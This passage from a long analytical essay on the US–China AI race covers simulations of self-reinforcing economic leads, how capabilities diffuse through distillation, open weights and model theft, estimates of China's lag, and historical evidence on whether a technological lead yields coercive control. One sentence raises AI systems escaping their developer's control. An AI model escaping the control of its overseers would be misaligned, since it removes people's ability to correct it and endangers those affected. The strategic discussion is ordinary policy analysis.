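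If better technology directly speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower, the technology gap grows even without this loop. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. A hardware shortage can also help the leader, although it slows the spread of AI at first. If the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, and running more AI improves its technology, the poorer follower cannot afford enough of the scarce hardware to catch up.

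### How often the lead becomes permanent

Nobody knows the strength of these effects, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. About 20 per cent converged. Between 39 and 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. The rest were diverging but hadn't got that far. In an essay also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, though some runs took only three, and at about 14.5 years without one. With a gap that large, a leader that invested a tenth of its output in hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output.

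These shares reflect the ranges Sytsma chose more than they reflect the world. He let the technology gap change at any rate from −0.30 to +0.50 a year, with every value equally likely. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, and every run above zero diverges whatever values are drawn from his other ranges, so his choice of ranges made more than 60 per cent of the simulations diverge. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a technology gap that grew by itself. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs, or about 5 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap.

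Sytsma took the lower end of the range from studies of how fast research loses its value. The upper end comes from estimates of automated AI research, combined with his assumptions that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives copying. The dispute over leaks is largely about that quarter. The model also assumes that catching up gets no easier, in percentage terms, as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if catching up did get easier, the gap could become very large but stay finite, instead of growing forever. The simulations therefore show how a lead could reinforce itself, but they give little idea of how likely this is.

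### Why acting early helps the follower

Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could use once the leader's income was five times its own. The stronger policy restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware, while the weaker limits where the leader can sell and use its AI.

| Policy at its strongest | Hundredfold gap avoided by year 20, with an intelligence explosion | The same without one |
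|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips and hardware | 12% | 93% |
| Limit sales and use abroad | 1% | 19% |

Restrictions work better when the follower imposes them earlier, because they slow more of the gap's growth. When the technology gap feeds on itself, strong restrictions imposed early prevent a hundredfold gap about 25 per cent of the time. Suppose that the logarithm of the income ratio grows exponentially at a rate of 0.3 a year, and a policy cuts this rate to 0.2. If the follower acts when the leader is twice as rich, the policy delays the hundredfold gap by 3.2 years. If it waits until the leader is five times as rich, the delay is only 1.8 years.

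The follower doesn't escape in either case, because the gap is still growing. Some of the runs that count as successes may also have reached a hundredfold gap after year 20. Only a policy that weakens the feedback enough to cross the threshold can close the gap. That is easier when the leader's advantage comes from investment, since the follower can interrupt the loop in several places.

The follower can deny the leader chips, minerals or machines only if it, or a country willing to help it, controls them. So far, the side that is ahead has imposed the main chip controls on the side trying to catch up.

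### Physical limits and foreign suppliers

Sytsma's main model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, but he also works out a version in which people remain partly necessary. If AI and people each contribute half of what he calls effective labour, using 10 per cent more AI raises the total by only about 5 per cent. A lead in the use of AI is then worth less, although it can still grow. The model also assumes that the leader's systems are reliable and stay under its control. If they were unreliable or escaped its control, faster use of AI could hurt the leader most. Katzke and Futerman think this danger could make winning worse than not racing.

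Tasks that AI cannot speed up may limit growth well before the economy approaches infinite output. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people would remain necessary if even one essential physical task were impossible to automate, however much computing power was available. In AI research itself, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human judgement and computing power for experiments and training as possible limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that growth slows if the share of tasks that only people can do falls too slowly. It also finds that for research to keep speeding up, AI must become cheaper to run, not just more capable, so that the number of automated researchers can grow.

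Even a small part of a job can cause a long delay if AI doesn't speed it up. Sytsma reports that a chip factory takes between two and a half and six and a half years to build. If AI did four-fifths of the work on a 30-month factory a hundred times faster, the other fifth would still take six months. If the economy also needed at least six months to double, a six-month lead would never make the leader more than twice as large as the follower.

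The same difficulty appears in Davidson's estimate for a single company trying to outgrow the world. The company might start with $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion elsewhere, and have nine months before others matched its AI. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's. If it doubled once a year, as he earlier estimated, the company would end with only $1.7 trillion. He has since become more open to faster doubling, because the company could have much better AI than the first AGI by the time it started building.

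None of these limits rules out explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. The outcome of a rivalry between countries depends on whether the leader overcomes the bottlenecks well before the follower does. A delay that holds up both sides equally gives the follower time to copy the leader.

Dependence on foreign suppliers also limits the leader. No country makes every part of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that would take others a long time to reproduce. If a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, as Davidson imagines, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. But the damage might not be equal. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output fell to a third of its output and the others fell only to half of theirs, the two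 sides would be level. Suppliers that nobody can quickly replace could also demand a large share of the leader's gains, or wait and sell to the follower. RAND's model leaves out these effects because it has no trade in goods between the blocs.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster because they save more of their output or care less about environmental rules. If so, China could end up ahead in industry even if America leads in AI. Sytsma's model cannot show this reversal when investment is slow to respond, because both blocs then have the same savings rate.

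### Whether outgrowing a rival creates a last period

A disarming strike is a single move, but outgrowing a rival takes years, during which the two governments would deal with each other many times. No particular round is the last, but the follower becomes less able to punish the leader by withholding trade or competing with it. In the six-month example, the follower's share of the two countries' combined output falls from 40 per cent to 14 and then to 2.

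Whether this undermines restraint depends on what happens to the leader's gain from cheating. In the original dilemma, a government that cheats gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. Suppose the follower's power to impose this loss falls by 10 per cent a round, while the gain from cheating stays at 2. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, the total discounted loss from punishment starts at about 8.5 points. Fourteen rounds later it is less than 2, and the leader no longer has a reason to hold back. If both governments could predict that round, restraint would unravel from it as it does from a fixed end date.

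If the gain from cheating also falls by 10 per cent a round, the threat stays about four times as large as that gain, and no round is the last. The gain could fall this way if the leader were cheating to win the follower's markets, which would matter less to it as its own economy grew, but it would not if the leader were cheating to claim most of the resources in space.

Gan shows how restraint can have an end date when countries gradually lose the power to respond. He models two countries that both pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. The gap between their systems stays the same, but a follower that secretly resumed development would need less time to catch up as the pause went on, from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. The leader would therefore have less time to notice and respond. In his example, the monitoring needed to deter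 cheating becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. His payoffs are illustrative, and he solves the game separately at each review date, so he doesn't ask whether governments that foresaw the agreement ending at month 18.9 would stop cooperating earlier.

Two governments would find it harder to agree on when the leader's advantage would become decisive if the gap between their economies widened gradually. The date would depend on how fast factories can double, how much the follower copies from the leader, and what foreign suppliers do. As with uncertain AI forecasts, doubt about the date could keep both governments restrained.

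Growth also gives the leader more to offer. Rendall and colleagues note that growth might ease rivalry by making resources less scarce, and that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements. A leader six times as large as its rival could raise the rival's income by 30 per cent by giving up 5 per cent of its own. At 51 times the size, giving up 1 per cent would raise the rival's income by about half. But as these payments become cheaper for the leader, the follower is less able to insist on them. The follower would do better to bargain early, while the leader still needs its markets and suppliers, and to ask for factories on its own soil or shares in the leading companies rather than a promise of future payments.

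## How long an AI lead lasts

Both routes to a permanent win would probably take years, and the United States leads China by only months. But that lead has persisted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. This is a time lead, meaning the follower needs that long to reach the leader's present capability. Such a lead can last for decades if both sides keep progressing at the same speed. To win for good, the leader must either lengthen its lead or be able to win within a few months.

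### How capabilities reach a rival

Diffusion, the spread of a capability to rivals, keeps the lead short, and published research is one of its channels. A paper describing a better training method lets every other laboratory skip the failed experiments behind it, and researchers want to publish because their reputations depend on it. A leading company can stop publishing and can limit what outsiders publish about it. Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove material that "could accelerate other AI developers". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that such secrecy conflicts with public debate and accountability.

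Companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly to win users from closed rivals. Nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so the models that reach the rest of the world this way are now mostly Chinese. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI planned to release its Kimi K3 with open weights in July 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. A government with plenty of chips but no AI laboratory can therefore stay fairly close to the frontier.

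A rival can learn even from a model it can't download. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Cheap access and many accounts make this faster. The leader can check who its customers are, limit their questions, hide the model's intermediate reasoning or keep its best model off the market, though the last gives up revenue. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) names a crackdown on distillation as one of the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

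Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that the model was partly distilled. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. One possible reason is that American models often refuse hacking requests, which leaves rivals little to copy.

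Theft is the fastest way for a rival to close the lead, because a trained model is a set of files. The Soviet Union needed years to turn stolen bomb designs into a weapon, but a stolen model will run at once on suitable chips. A widely used scale rates companies' security from one to five, where a company at level five can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and that they could not reach four or five within months. Better security also slows the company's own researchers, who need access to the model. A thief still needs the skill to improve the stolen model. If it stole the leader's newest model every six months and made no progress of its own, it would be three months behind on average.

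Some knowledge, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a huge training run from breaking down, is mainly in people's heads and spreads when they change jobs. The leader can pay its staff more, bind them with contracts or restrict where they work. It can also refuse visas to foreign researchers, but then it loses people it might have hired. *AI’s Economic Winners*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent.

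No leader can prevent a rival from making the same discovery independently, and the more laboratories work on a problem, the sooner this is likely to happen. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, while mainly three companies compete at the American frontier. The leader can slow such discoveries by limiting the supply of chips, but in June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released a strong model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Still, Tang Jie of Tsinghua University says in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that China needs better chips and more breakthroughs of its own, rather than improvements on other people's.

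### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index and measures how far Chinese models lag by the time since American models reached the same score. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 145 in December 2025, seven and a half months after OpenAI's o3 passed that level. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the later DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two benchmarks whose questions are not public. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, reports how far Chinese models' scores fall short of American ones. Others, including thezvi and Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, rely on their own judgement.

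| Source | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models on its index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| thezvi | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Benchmark scores | Autumn 2026 | About 3 per cent |
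| Zhang Yaqin, in China Daily | Leading models | October 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

These sources disagree even about whether the gap is growing. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from 15 per cent early in 2026 to 6 per cent in June and 3 per cent by the autumn. The Decoder reported that CAISI thought the gap was widening, and Ahmed wrote in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

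Part of the disagreement comes from measuring a lead as a percentage gap in test scores. If one model gets 97 answers out of 100 right and another gets 94, the gap is about 3 per cent, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes. Scores also bunch together near the top of an old test, even when the models differ greatly on harder work.

The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly equal to the American models then available, while CAISI placed it near GPT-5, which was eight months old. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but the stronger Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Private questions are the best protection against models trained to do well on familiar tests. This favours CAISI's estimate, although it covers only one model in one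 month. A gap of four to eight months fits most of the evidence for 2026.

### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

All of these comparisons use public models, and companies often have better ones they haven't released. Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview of its Mythos model in April 2026 and released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone in June. For about two months, most people could not use the strongest Claude model.

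METR's assessment included a chart of internal and public Anthropic models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) compared two of the internal models with public ones of the same date and found them 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend of 29 points a year. The internal and public models were probably different versions of the same underlying models, so the comparison is little evidence of how far ahead an entirely new internal model might be.

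The American lead is longer than public tests suggest only if American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do. If they hold them back two months longer, a six-month gap in public tests means an eight-month lead. Rivals can't download or distil a model that its owner never releases, so they can match it only by stealing it, hiring the owner's staff or making the same discoveries themselves.

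Better data on the gap between American and Chinese models may come from pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the record of Anthropic's pretraining loss, a month after OpenAI published its own. If Chinese companies released the same figures for comparable text, outsiders could compare the underlying models directly. That comparison could show a larger gap than ordinary benchmarks do, because Kimi K3 is, in thezvi's view, further behind in pretraining than in the later training.

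### Why the same few months can mean a larger gap

The gap in capability between a leader and a follower can widen while the lead in time stays constant, as with two growing economies. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate for METR that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

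Six months is 1.67 doublings, so the leader can complete tasks about 3.2 times as long as a follower six months behind can. If the leader can complete 27-hour tasks, the follower can complete tasks of about 8.5 hours. After another year on the same trend, the leader would be at about 270 hours and the follower at 86. The ratio would still be 3.2, but the difference would have grown from 18 hours to more than 180.

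If progress speeds up, the ratio grows as well. METR's estimate of the doubling time in March 2025 was about seven months.

| Time lead | Ratio of task lengths, doubling every 7 months | Ratio, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |

China could therefore halve the time by which it trails without getting any closer in capability. Something like this may have happened on Epoch AI's index. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about 9 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a lag of seven to eight months. In 2026 the best open-weight models have been 8 points behind on average, but because each month now brings more progress, as thezvi has noted, that is a lag of only four months.

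These ratios don't measure national power, and a task 3.2 times longer isn't 3.2 times harder. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent change would put the six-month ratio between 2.9 and 3.6.

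A more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. This error would cancel out in a comparison between two countries if it affected both equally. But Naam also found that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the extrapolated ones. If so, a six-month lead is worth less in practice than the table suggests.

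### Falling costs and better algorithms

Cheaper AI helps the follower. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, matching the capabilities of the leader's current best model will cost a little more than a quarter as much in six months. A rival that needs a fixed level of capability, such as enough to hide its missile launchers, will soon be able to afford it.

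Costs fall equally for the leader, which can then run more copies of its best model or spend the savings on developing a better one. Falling costs therefore end an advantage that depends on reaching some fixed level first, but do little to end one that depends on staying ahead.

Denying rivals the largest computing clusters may not be enough to protect an AI lead if they can learn the leader's algorithms. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations. Epoch AI estimates that two leading Chinese models of 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Max, used about 4 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25, though the second figure is speculative. By these estimates, the Chinese companies would have needed at most 7 to 24 times as much computing power to match the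 training of most of those Claude models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, drew a similar conclusion about treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters. Another commenter replied that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the biggest ones may have used more.

Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it to test new ideas. A country with more chips can also find better algorithms sooner, and that advantage lasts as long as it can keep the algorithms secret.

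### Whether a small lead could be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a lead of this size could bring a decisive advantage. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. Progress may be smooth enough that a country with level-30 AI could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Coming first would then bring little unless the leader was also far ahead. Those who favour racing seem to assume instead that, at some level, the leader can dominate anyone even one level behind.

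They then give reasons why getting far ahead is hard. Each further gain may take more data and computing power than the one before, which would make pushing the frontier forward harder than catching up to it. The follower can also distil or steal what the leader has built.

They accept one important reply, that AI could improve the algorithms used to train its successors. If those gains don't also run into diminishing returns, a short lead could become a large one before the follower caught up. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without a shortage of computing power holding it back. He takes this as evidence against the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but thinks bottlenecks could still appear later. He says that whether progress would keep accelerating "could go either way", but even if it doesn't, he expects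 full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

Suppose progress at today's speed brings one level a month, so a six-month lead is six levels. The leader automates its research and moves three times as fast for six months, until the follower can do the same. The leader climbs 18 levels and the follower 6, so the gap grows to 18. If a decisive advantage takes 15 levels, as in the example above, the leader now has one. If automation only doubles the speed, the gap grows to 12 levels, which is too small for a decisive advantage, though the follower is still exactly six months behind in both cases.

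This calculation leaves out diffusion. If the follower stole the automated researcher in the first month, most of the new gap would never open. Secrecy is therefore most valuable to the leader, and theft most valuable to the follower, in the six months after the leader automates its research.

### Copying a weapon and using a technology

Models may be easier to copy than the weapons they help build. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that modern weapons have become so complex that imitation is much harder than it was a century ago. Germany built its own version of the British battleship *Dreadnought* within a few years. China has had far more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive espionage. Stolen plans don't include the experience of the engineers and suppliers who made thousands of parts work together.

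Their argument applies only partly to AI. A copied model works exactly like the original, whereas a copied fighter design is only the start of a long industrial project. But training the next model, like building aircraft, depends on experience that no file contains, so a country that stole a model could still fall behind again. And if the leader used its AI to design new sensors or interceptors, a rival with the same AI might still need years to copy them. The leader would first have to build them in large numbers, though, and its models' ability to do longer tasks wouldn't make its factories work 3.2 times faster.

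The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that inventing a technology first matters as much as using it widely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied earlier industrial revolutions and found that the countries that rose were those that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of chemistry, but the United States was better at spreading new machine tools and production methods, partly because it trained many ordinary engineers. This spread took decades. He and Allan Dafoe have applied the same reasoning to armed forces, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite that work to argue that AI is unlikely to bring rapid military dominance.

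Early evidence supports Ding in one respect, because the countries that build AI are not always the ones that use it most. A Microsoft report cited by the Council on Foreign Relations ranks the United States 24th in the share of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. In a late-2025 survey of more than 5,000 European firms, only 7 per cent used AI significantly. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's national programmes are meant to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and government services. On Ding's view, China could gain more from six-month-old models than the United States gains from the newest ones.

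Past technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them and reorganise their work. AGI could do much of this itself, so it might spread in years rather than decades in the country that had it first. That country would still need new equipment, permission from regulators and managers willing to hand over the work.

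## Turning a lead into control over a rival

A state that keeps its lead in AI for long enough still has to turn that lead into power over a rival. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, compares AI to electricity rather than nuclear weapons, because armed forces have to build it into other things before it helps them. At least seven steps separate a better model from lasting control of a rival.

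| Step | What AI could speed up | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Design of new weapons | Calculation, simulation, the search for ideas | Experiments and measurements |
| Testing | Planning trials and analysing results | Physical trials against realistic defences |
| Manufacture | Factory design, robot labour | Factories, materials, energy |
| Fielding | Software, training, logistics | Budgets, crews, new plans and habits |
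| A credible threat | Finding targets, predicting reactions | The leader's willingness to act, and the rival's belief in it |
| The rival's submission | Very little | The rival's will |
| Enforcement for years afterwards | Surveillance | Access to the rival's territory, and every later government's resolve |

### Where the time goes

AI could greatly shorten the design step. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper for OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old rate, before the United States had deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines.

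Speeding up science doesn't speed up the arrival of new weapons by the same amount. Suppose a sensor network takes four years to design, two to test, four to build and two to field, twelve in all. If AI makes only the design work ten times faster, the total falls to 8.4 years. It falls to 1.2 years if AI speeds up all four steps tenfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects something closer to the second case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, where robot factories multiply quickly and produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it.

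A long delay between developing an AI model and building weapons with it slows the rival as well as the leader. If both countries need seven years, a six-month lead in models becomes a six-month lead in weapons. The leader then has six months to threaten the rival, get it to submit and start enforcing that submission. The rival may also have watched the weapons being built for years.

The last three steps depend mostly on people. Strategists distinguish deterrence, which persuades a rival not to act, from compellence, which makes it give something up or change what it is doing. A rival with surviving nuclear weapons only has to deter the leader, while the leader has to compel the rival, which is usually harder.

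Enforcement has often failed even after a complete military victory. The victors of 1918 limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, but their inspectors left in 1927 and Germany was openly rearming by 1935. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, United Nations inspectors entered the country to find and destroy its banned weapons. In 1998 Iraq refused to readmit them despite American and British threats.

Restraint is more likely to survive if these steps are difficult. In the earlier calculation, q was the chance that racing would win a permanent prize. It equals the chance of gaining a large lead multiplied by the chance of turning that lead into lasting control. With a prize of 10 points a round and a discount factor of 0.9, restraint survived if q was below about 0.20. If racing brings a large lead half the time, restraint survives if fewer than about 40 per cent of those leads turn into lasting control.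 With a prize of 100 points and the same chance of a large lead, the share of leads that turn into lasting control would have to be below 4 per cent.

### The American atomic monopoly

The best historical test is the American monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949. It gave the United States no control over the Soviet Union, even though the United States also produced roughly half of the world's manufactured goods and the Soviet Union had just lost some 27 million people in the Second World War.

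Building and deploying atomic bombs took years. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in 1982 that the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. Crews stored them in parts, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1948, only about 30 bombers could carry them. The stockpile then grew to about 170 in 1949.

Even a large attack might not have made the Soviet government surrender. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

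American leaders rarely threatened openly to use the bomb. President Truman suggested in his memoirs that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 by threatening to use it, but Perkovich (2017) writes in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* that he never made such a threat. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain. They were the same type of plane that had attacked Hiroshima, but these ones could not carry atomic bombs. The American monopoly did not stop Stalin from starting the blockade, though it may have discouraged him from shooting down the planes that supplied the city.

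The Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, was the closest the United States came to a scheme for enforcement. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and inspect the rest, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy the bombs first, and would not give up its own veto. The plan would have required the Soviet government to admit foreign inspectors and abandon its own bomb programme, while the Americans kept the knowledge of how to build a bomb. It refused and continued the programme.

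Some Americans were willing to protect the monopoly by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. No president adopted this policy, and on 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date, so the government didn't know that summer how soon its monopoly would end.

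The debate over preventive war grew more serious after the Soviet test. *A "Wasting Asset"*, published by the historian Marc Trachtenberg in the winter of 1988–89, shows that officials worried about a nuclear advantage that was bound to shrink, and that many of them took seriously the idea of striking first. NSC 68, a review of American strategy written in April 1950, rejected the idea on the grounds that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and would not by itself make the Soviet government give in. President Eisenhower wondered in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but his government ruled out preventive war the next year.

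A shortage of bombs explains part of this restraint, especially before 1948. But the United States had far more bombs by 1950, and its leaders still disliked the idea of attacking and doubted that an attack would make the Soviet Union submit. The monopoly might have ended differently under a more ruthless government, but a single case isn't enough to tell how.

### How AI might differ from the bomb

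An atomic bomb did not help its owner build more bombs. AI could speed up the design of the next weapon and perhaps the factories that make it, so a leader might get through the early steps much faster than the United States did after 1945.

AI could also make more useful threats possible. A nuclear attack is a poor way to seize a city or territory because it destroys what the attacker wants. Drones and cyberattacks might disable an army or take a port while leaving most of the country intact. If such an attack killed far fewer people, a leader might be more willing to threaten it, and the rival more likely to believe the threat. AI surveillance could also partly replace the inspectors whom the Soviet Union refused to admit.

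Surprise may also matter. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) point out that states usually enter a crisis knowing roughly what the other side can do. States that expect to lose tend to give way early, so the ones that remain are determined and hard to coerce. A weapon the rival didn't know about bypasses this process, as the atomic bomb did with Japan in 1945. A secret AI capability might have the same effect. But the leader would have to reveal enough of it to be believed, and the rival could then start looking for a defence.

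Other differences favour the weaker side. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1945, whereas China has a nuclear force that would probably survive an attack. An American lead in AI is also a matter of months, while the atomic monopoly lasted four years.

### How often threats from stronger states succeed

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann examined 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each, one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force.

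| Who made the threat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| States with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| States without nuclear weapons | 32% |
| States with nuclear weapons, against a target with none | 16% |
| All other cases | 33% |

When Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for conventional strength, the issue at stake and other factors, nuclear weapons still brought no advantage. All but four of the failed threats by nuclear states on their list were against states without nuclear weapons. The United States could not get North Korea to release the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, or Iran to release its hostages in 1979, although neither target would have lost much by agreeing. In a separate analysis of 348 territorial disputes, nuclear states won concessions 35 per cent of the time and non-nuclear states 36 per cent.

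Their explanation is that nuclear threats made for gain are hard to believe. Other countries would punish a state that used nuclear weapons to take something, and the target usually cares more about keeping what it has than the challenger does about getting it. Ferguson (2026) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that Henry Kissinger saw a similar problem in 1957. A threat to start an all-out nuclear war lacked credibility because the risk of catastrophe was so high.

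Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, reached the opposite conclusion in a 2013 paper. He argues that nuclear superiority matters because the superior state expects to lose less in a nuclear war. Suppose two states would each lose 10 by backing down, but in a war one would lose 100 and the other 200. The first should stand firm as long as the risk of war is below 10 per cent, the second only while it is below 5 per cent, so the second should give way sooner. In data on 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises, Kroenig found that the superior side was more likely to win. His later chapter *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* reports that the superior side was over ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals.

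Each side has attacked the other's data. Kroenig said that 10 of the 29 models in an online appendix by Sechser and Fuhrmann linked having nuclear weapons to significantly less success, which he considered a sign of bad coding. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied in their chapter that about 85 per cent of the crises in the database he used contain no coercive threat. Many studies that use such data count the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, although the threat had failed and the United States had to fight. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that having weapons able to survive an attack seemed to matter more than having more of them. They warned that the sample was small and the results depended on the choice of model.

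Success rates also don't measure how much states gain from their threats, and more data wouldn't fix that. A post on the political science blog *Duck of Minerva* imagines strong states that demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute and weak states that demand 30 per cent. If both succeed half the time, the strong states still get three times as much. Downes and Glaser add that most threats by nuclear states had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They find only ten real nuclear threats of this kind since 1945, of which about 30 per cent succeeded.

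Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, suggest that studies disagree because different crises work in different ways. So the record shows that a large advantage often fails to produce even small concessions, not that superiority is useless. Permanent submission would be a far larger demand than most in the data. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argued that great strength can even hurt a challenger, because a target that gives in to a powerful state expects it to demand more later. A rival that expected to lose all power to resist later would have a particularly strong reason to refuse now.

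### Genius, speed and supply in war

If threats fail, the leader may have to fight. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Perry World House, 2025), Weisiger argues that AGI would help an army but that people are likely to overestimate how much.

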